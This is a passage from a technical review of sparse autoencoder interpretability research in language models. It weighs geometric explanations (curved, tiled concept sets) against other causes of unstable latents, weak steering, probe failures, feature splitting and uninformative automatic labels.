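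The published curve is an average over many tokens at each count, and individual activations may be much messier. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared individual token activations with a fixed helix, for counts between 20 and 300, and got an R² of only 0.18 before any fine-tuning. The choice of helix might explain the poor fit, but the result is still a reason not to judge a shape by averages alone.

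The character count can be calculated exactly from the token lengths, so it isn't really a belief either. The model's estimate of it is imprecise, though, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an activation's distance from zero within the subspace could indicate the model's confidence. They didn't study how the model handles that uncertainty.

### Has anyone found a fractal?

None of these experiments found a fractal in a language model. The closest result is from *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, which fed Qwen3 1.7B long sequences of tokens from artificial hidden Markov models. The model had never been trained on these processes and had to infer their rules from the prompt. For a process with three states, a linear probe recovered a triangle of beliefs with fractal-like structure, though it was visibly noisy even when R² was high.

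The sequences were not natural text, and the researchers judged the structure from a plot without estimating its dimension. The only control the paper reports for the plot is shuffling the beliefs, which is a weaker check than using an untrained network.

It is also somewhat unclear what the fractal represents. The researchers edited activations to match the beliefs of several simpler predictors, and the edits based on a predictor that sees only the last few tokens had the most consistent effect on the model's output. They conclude that the model approximates Bayesian updating using a short window of tokens. With three possible tokens, a four-token window already divides the triangle into 81 small regions, and a noisy plot of these would look much like a noisy plot of the full fractal. In another model, OLMo 2 1B, the probe recovered the beliefs well, but even replacing the whole activation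 at the current position did not change the prediction as expected.

Fractal belief sets may also be rare in natural language. Thousands of tokens each give a little evidence about a variable, so the regions they move the belief into should overlap far more than in Mess3 and leave few gaps.

The following rough estimate for Jerpelea's planted variable is not from the paper. Each token carries only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state. Together with the ring's transition probabilities, this gives contraction rates that sum to roughly one nat per token across the simplex's seven dimensions. Ordinary text usually has an entropy of at least two nats per token. When the entropy exceeds the total contraction, the dimension formula used for Mess3 gives its maximum value, here seven. That is only an upper bound, but it agrees with Jerpelea's plot of the exact beliefs, which fill a ring-shaped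 region with no visible gaps. For a variable like this one, a dictionary would have to capture a solid shape in several dimensions, and preserving fractal detail would hardly matter.

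## Tracing a failed dictionary to its cause

A dictionary may work badly on a language model because it has broken up a continuous shape. Bhalla and colleagues argue that continuous geometry explains three common complaints about SAEs: different training runs learn different latents, steering with a single latent is ineffective or brittle, and automatic labels are hard to get right. They attribute many negative findings to a mismatch between single directions and curved sets. But each complaint also has explanations that don't involve curvature.

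### Different latents from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of latents were shared. With 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. Across nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

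One simple explanation is that a circle has no natural starting point, so one run can centre its tiles at 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on, while another centres them halfway between those angles. Both dictionaries reconstruct the circle equally well. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar possibility.

But a calculation not taken from any of the papers shows that the decoder directions of shifted tiles would usually still match. Two directions have a cosine above 0.7 if they are less than about 45.6 degrees apart. If each run spaces four or more latents evenly around a circle, every latent has a counterpart within 45 degrees. The match is lost only if the set fills several dimensions. In six dimensions, a latent matches only about 4% of directions, so if two runs each scattered ten latents there at random, only about a third would have a match.

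Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the geometric account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each decoder direction reappeared, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. But the main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also described the unstable latents in other runs well, so the unstable latents were not random.

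Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. By the calculation above, evenly spaced latents in a plane would have matched across runs, so the SAEs must have covered the plane unevenly or let some latents point partly out of it.

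In GPT-2, the shared subspace is far larger than any one belief set or loop of weekdays. Its effective rank is about 60% of the dimension of the activation space, compared with 80% for the stable latents. The unstable latents also fire rarely, contribute little to reconstruction and mostly respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent comes from a shared subspace.

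Other causes clearly contribute:

- **Too little training data.** Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents that strictly matched rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. More data doesn't remove the problem entirely, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.
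- **The type of SAE.** On the same GPT-2 activations, only 0.3% of latents were unstable in an L1 SAE, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents. The L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83% against 89%), but the geometry was identical, so geometry alone can't account for the difference.
- **A lack of learned structure.** When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared. That network had no learned concepts to tile.

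Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take the opposite view to Bhalla and colleagues. They argue that activations are sums of separate, fixed features, and that small SAEs learn the most common ones first. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents reappeared in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. They suggest that curves for dates and colours can arise from ordinary features that tend to be active together.

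Their main proof doesn't cover beliefs because it assumes that, for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other. The three corner latents of a Mess3 belief violate this assumption if the SAE's constant vector is zero, because all three are then active at every token.

Bhalla and colleagues' artificial mixture of shapes could help decide between these explanations, because it contains both line segments and surfaces. If geometry causes the instability, latents for the segments should reappear across seeds, while latents for the spheres and tori should differ between seeds but stay within the same subspaces. If the segment latents are just as unstable, the training method is a more likely cause.

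### Weak steering

Steering with an SAE means amplifying a latent while the model writes, to push the text towards a concept. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, SAEs steered poorly. A language model rated the results for 500 concepts on a scale from 0 to 2. The table gives the scores that *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports for two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

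| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering direction learned from labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench ran it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues ran it, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues ran it, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |

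Arad and colleagues attribute the failure to the choice of latents. Some latents, common in early layers, detect a pattern in the input but have little effect on the output. Others promote particular words, and few do both. To find the second kind, they amplify a latent once after the words "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with its decoder direction become likely.

Selecting latents this way helped, but most of the gain came from other differences in the set-up at layer 31, where the score had already risen from 0.140 to 0.387 before any selection. The selection also appears to drop weak latents from the test without replacing them. If so, the final scores cover an easier set of concepts than the baseline scores do.

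Other comparisons are mixed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can beat simple baselines but that prompting is hard to match. It also questions AxBench's judge, which sometimes gave a concept score of zero to text that fully matched the intended topic. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), the difference between average activations worked better than an SAE for producing JSON or lowercase text and about as well on reasoning tasks.

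Curvature can't explain why SAEs scored below the other steering methods in AxBench. ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means also push activations in a single fixed direction, so they should move activations off a curved surface in the same way.

Tiling is a more plausible geometric explanation. A latent that covers one small region points towards only part of a concept, while the difference between averages reflects all of it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives this some support, finding that choosing latents by their statistical scores alone is not optimal and that adding related latents could help. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that crowding among decoder directions partly predicts how strongly a latent needs to be amplified, with absolute rank correlations of up to 0.546. But splitting ordinary concepts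 into narrower ones would also produce related latents and crowded directions.

Arad and colleagues' explanation does not depend on geometry, and it has independent support. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained SAEs on models of artificial languages and found that latents correlated with an input feature did not always affect the model's computation. Steering with a whole group of neighbouring latents could distinguish this explanation from tiling. The group should work much better than its best member if the concept is tiled, but it should also fail if the latents only detect the concept.

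### Steering along a curve

Goodfire tested the effect of curvature more directly, on concepts whose shape is known. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They also fitted a curve through the average output probabilities for each answer.

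They then moved the activations from one day to another in 50 steps, along either a straight line or the first curve. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows the result for the path from Monday to Friday. Probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday along the curve. The changes along the straight line were noisy, and some predicted words were not weekdays.

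Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs, so lower is better.

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The ratios are more informative than the values themselves, because the values may not be on the scale the paper describes. The paper defines the score as the negative logarithm of the overlap between two distributions, averaged along the path. By that definition, a score of 13.49 would mean a typical overlap of about one in 700,000, which seems too small to be right.

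They also searched in the other direction, for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were, with an R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's computation, because the search targeted the outputs, not the activation curve.

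The method also worked for a surface. The model's input was a random walk on a five-by-five grid with words assigned to its positions. Steering along the fitted surface could change either the row or the column while leaving the other almost unchanged.

As in the number experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, some of the odd outputs on the straight path could be reasonable. An observer undecided between Monday and Friday would give both high probabilities without favouring Wednesday. The unrelated words are harder to explain this way. Comparing the outputs on the straight path with weighted averages of the outputs at its two ends would show how much of the oddness is real damage rather than indecision.

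The experiment also didn't use an SAE. The straight lines ran between average activations, so the results show that curved paths suit these concepts better, but not that curvature causes individual latents to score poorly. In all four question tasks, the concept was also the answer, and the researchers knew the order of its values in advance. They leave more abstract concepts, such as refusal and flattery, to future work.

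*Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature of artificial activations on patches of a sphere. Straight-line steering failed at high curvature, while a curved method remained stable. A similar comparison in a language model could include single latents and groups of latents, and test them on both curved concepts and concepts that are simply present or absent. If the geometric account is right, the curved method should have no advantage on concepts that are simply present or absent.

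### Detecting harmful prompts

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported that probes built on SAE latents were worse than linear probes on the activations at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially prompts unlike those in the training set. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

An ordinary linear probe reads a single direction, so its success means harmful intent could be detected without following a curve. But the dictionary could still tile the concept, splitting it among several latents. A linear probe also reads the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku accurately, even though the dictionary divides that count among ten latents. A probe restricted to a few latents would use only part of such a set.

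A simpler explanation is that the SAE discarded some of the relevant information. Its training text may have contained few similar prompts, or common features may have crowded out rare ones.

Fitting an unrestricted linear probe to the SAE's reconstructions would help decide between these explanations. If the probe does as well as one fitted to the original activations, the information is preserved but spread across many latents, as in tiling. If it does worse, the SAE has lost information, and no grouping of the latents will recover it.

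### Feature splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem called absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to fire in some cases where it should. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words starting with L, which may stay inactive at "lion" because a more specific latent for that word is active.

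We would expect splitting if an SAE used its extra latents to tile a continuous set more finely. But both problems can also arise when every feature is a straight direction. Suppose a network represents "starts with L" by the direction **a** and "lion" by the direction **b**, so that the activation for "lion" is **a** + **b**. An SAE with one latent for each direction must activate both to reconstruct it. A single latent along **a** + **b** can reconstruct it alone, so sparsity favours that latent, and the "starts with L" latent stays inactive on "lion".

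The two explanations lead to different predictions for very large dictionaries. Tiling should keep getting finer, at least until adding latents no longer helps. Peng and colleagues predict that the broad latent will return once the SAE has enough latents and enough of them can be active at once.

This pattern appeared for inputs beginning with "a". In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on 88% to 100% of the examples for each of four two-letter beginnings (ab, ah, ap and as). With 2,048 latents, the best broad latent fired on only 24% to 39% of the examples for three of the four, which now had their own narrow latents. With 131,072 latents, a broad latent again fired on at least 93% of the examples for all four, and the narrow latents remained.

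The larger SAEs also had more active latents. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared, so the splitting in this case came mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. Too little training data is a less likely cause of absorption, because Ghosh and colleagues found that more data did not consistently reduce it.

These results don't show what happens to a continuous set, because letter combinations are separate categories. The same experiment on dates or colours would be more informative, and it should also track the cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. Latents that tile a fixed curve have to move closer together as their number grows, while latents for separate features do not. For the "a" combinations, the median cosine over all pairs fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the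 one with 131,072.

### Labels that also fit untrained networks

Automatic labelling uses a language model to describe what activates a latent, then tests whether the description predicts where the latent fires. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a latent covering part of a curved set can be interpreted only together with its neighbours, so a label based on that latent alone may be uninformative or wrong.

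Geometry explains some kinds of bad label better than others. A latent that covers one region of a curve can have an accurate label, as the temperature latents in Llama do. So if geometry is the cause, we should expect many labels that score well but miss the larger structure. Latents that respond to several separate regions, such as those for the last digit of a year, are more likely to have low-scoring labels.

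In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that, conversely, labels can score well when there is little to find. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 latents and then judged whether highlighted words in new examples activated them.

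In many settings, trained and random models scored similarly, especially larger models. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. This suggests that much of the score comes from the text itself. As long as each word has a consistent vector, an SAE can learn an easily labeled latent for that word.

The random networks had learned nothing, so the geometry of learned concepts can't explain this result. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words activated each SAE latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they continued to respond to one or a few.

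Stability across seeds distinguishes the two cases better than labels do. Gerasimov and colleagues found many stable latents in a trained GPT-2 and few in a random one, although labels for the random model's latents could still score highly.

One could test the geometric explanation of poor labels by giving the labelling model a group of latents, ordered by where each one fires on the shape, and asking for a single description. If geometry is the problem, that description should predict the activations better than separate labels do, and the improvement should be larger than for groups from an untrained network.

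### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | What geometry predicts | What else could cause it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents differ between seeds | The subspaces reappear even when the latents don't | Too little training data; the TopK rule | Whether latents for known line segments are stable |
| A single latent steers weakly | A group of neighbouring latents works much better | The latent detects the concept but doesn't affect the output | Its effect on the output, alone and with its neighbours |
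| Straight-line steering gives odd outputs | A curved path works better, but only for curved concepts | The outputs reflect indecision between the two ends | Whether the outputs are averages of those at the two ends |
| A few latents do worse than a linear probe | The information is scattered over many latents | The SAE discarded the information | A linear probe on the full reconstruction |
| A broad latent splits as the dictionary grows | Tiles get finer and closer together | Too few active latents; general and specific features that occur together | Larger dictionaries with more active latents |
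| Labels score well but explain little | A label for the whole group works better | The latents respond to individual words | The same scores on an untrained network |
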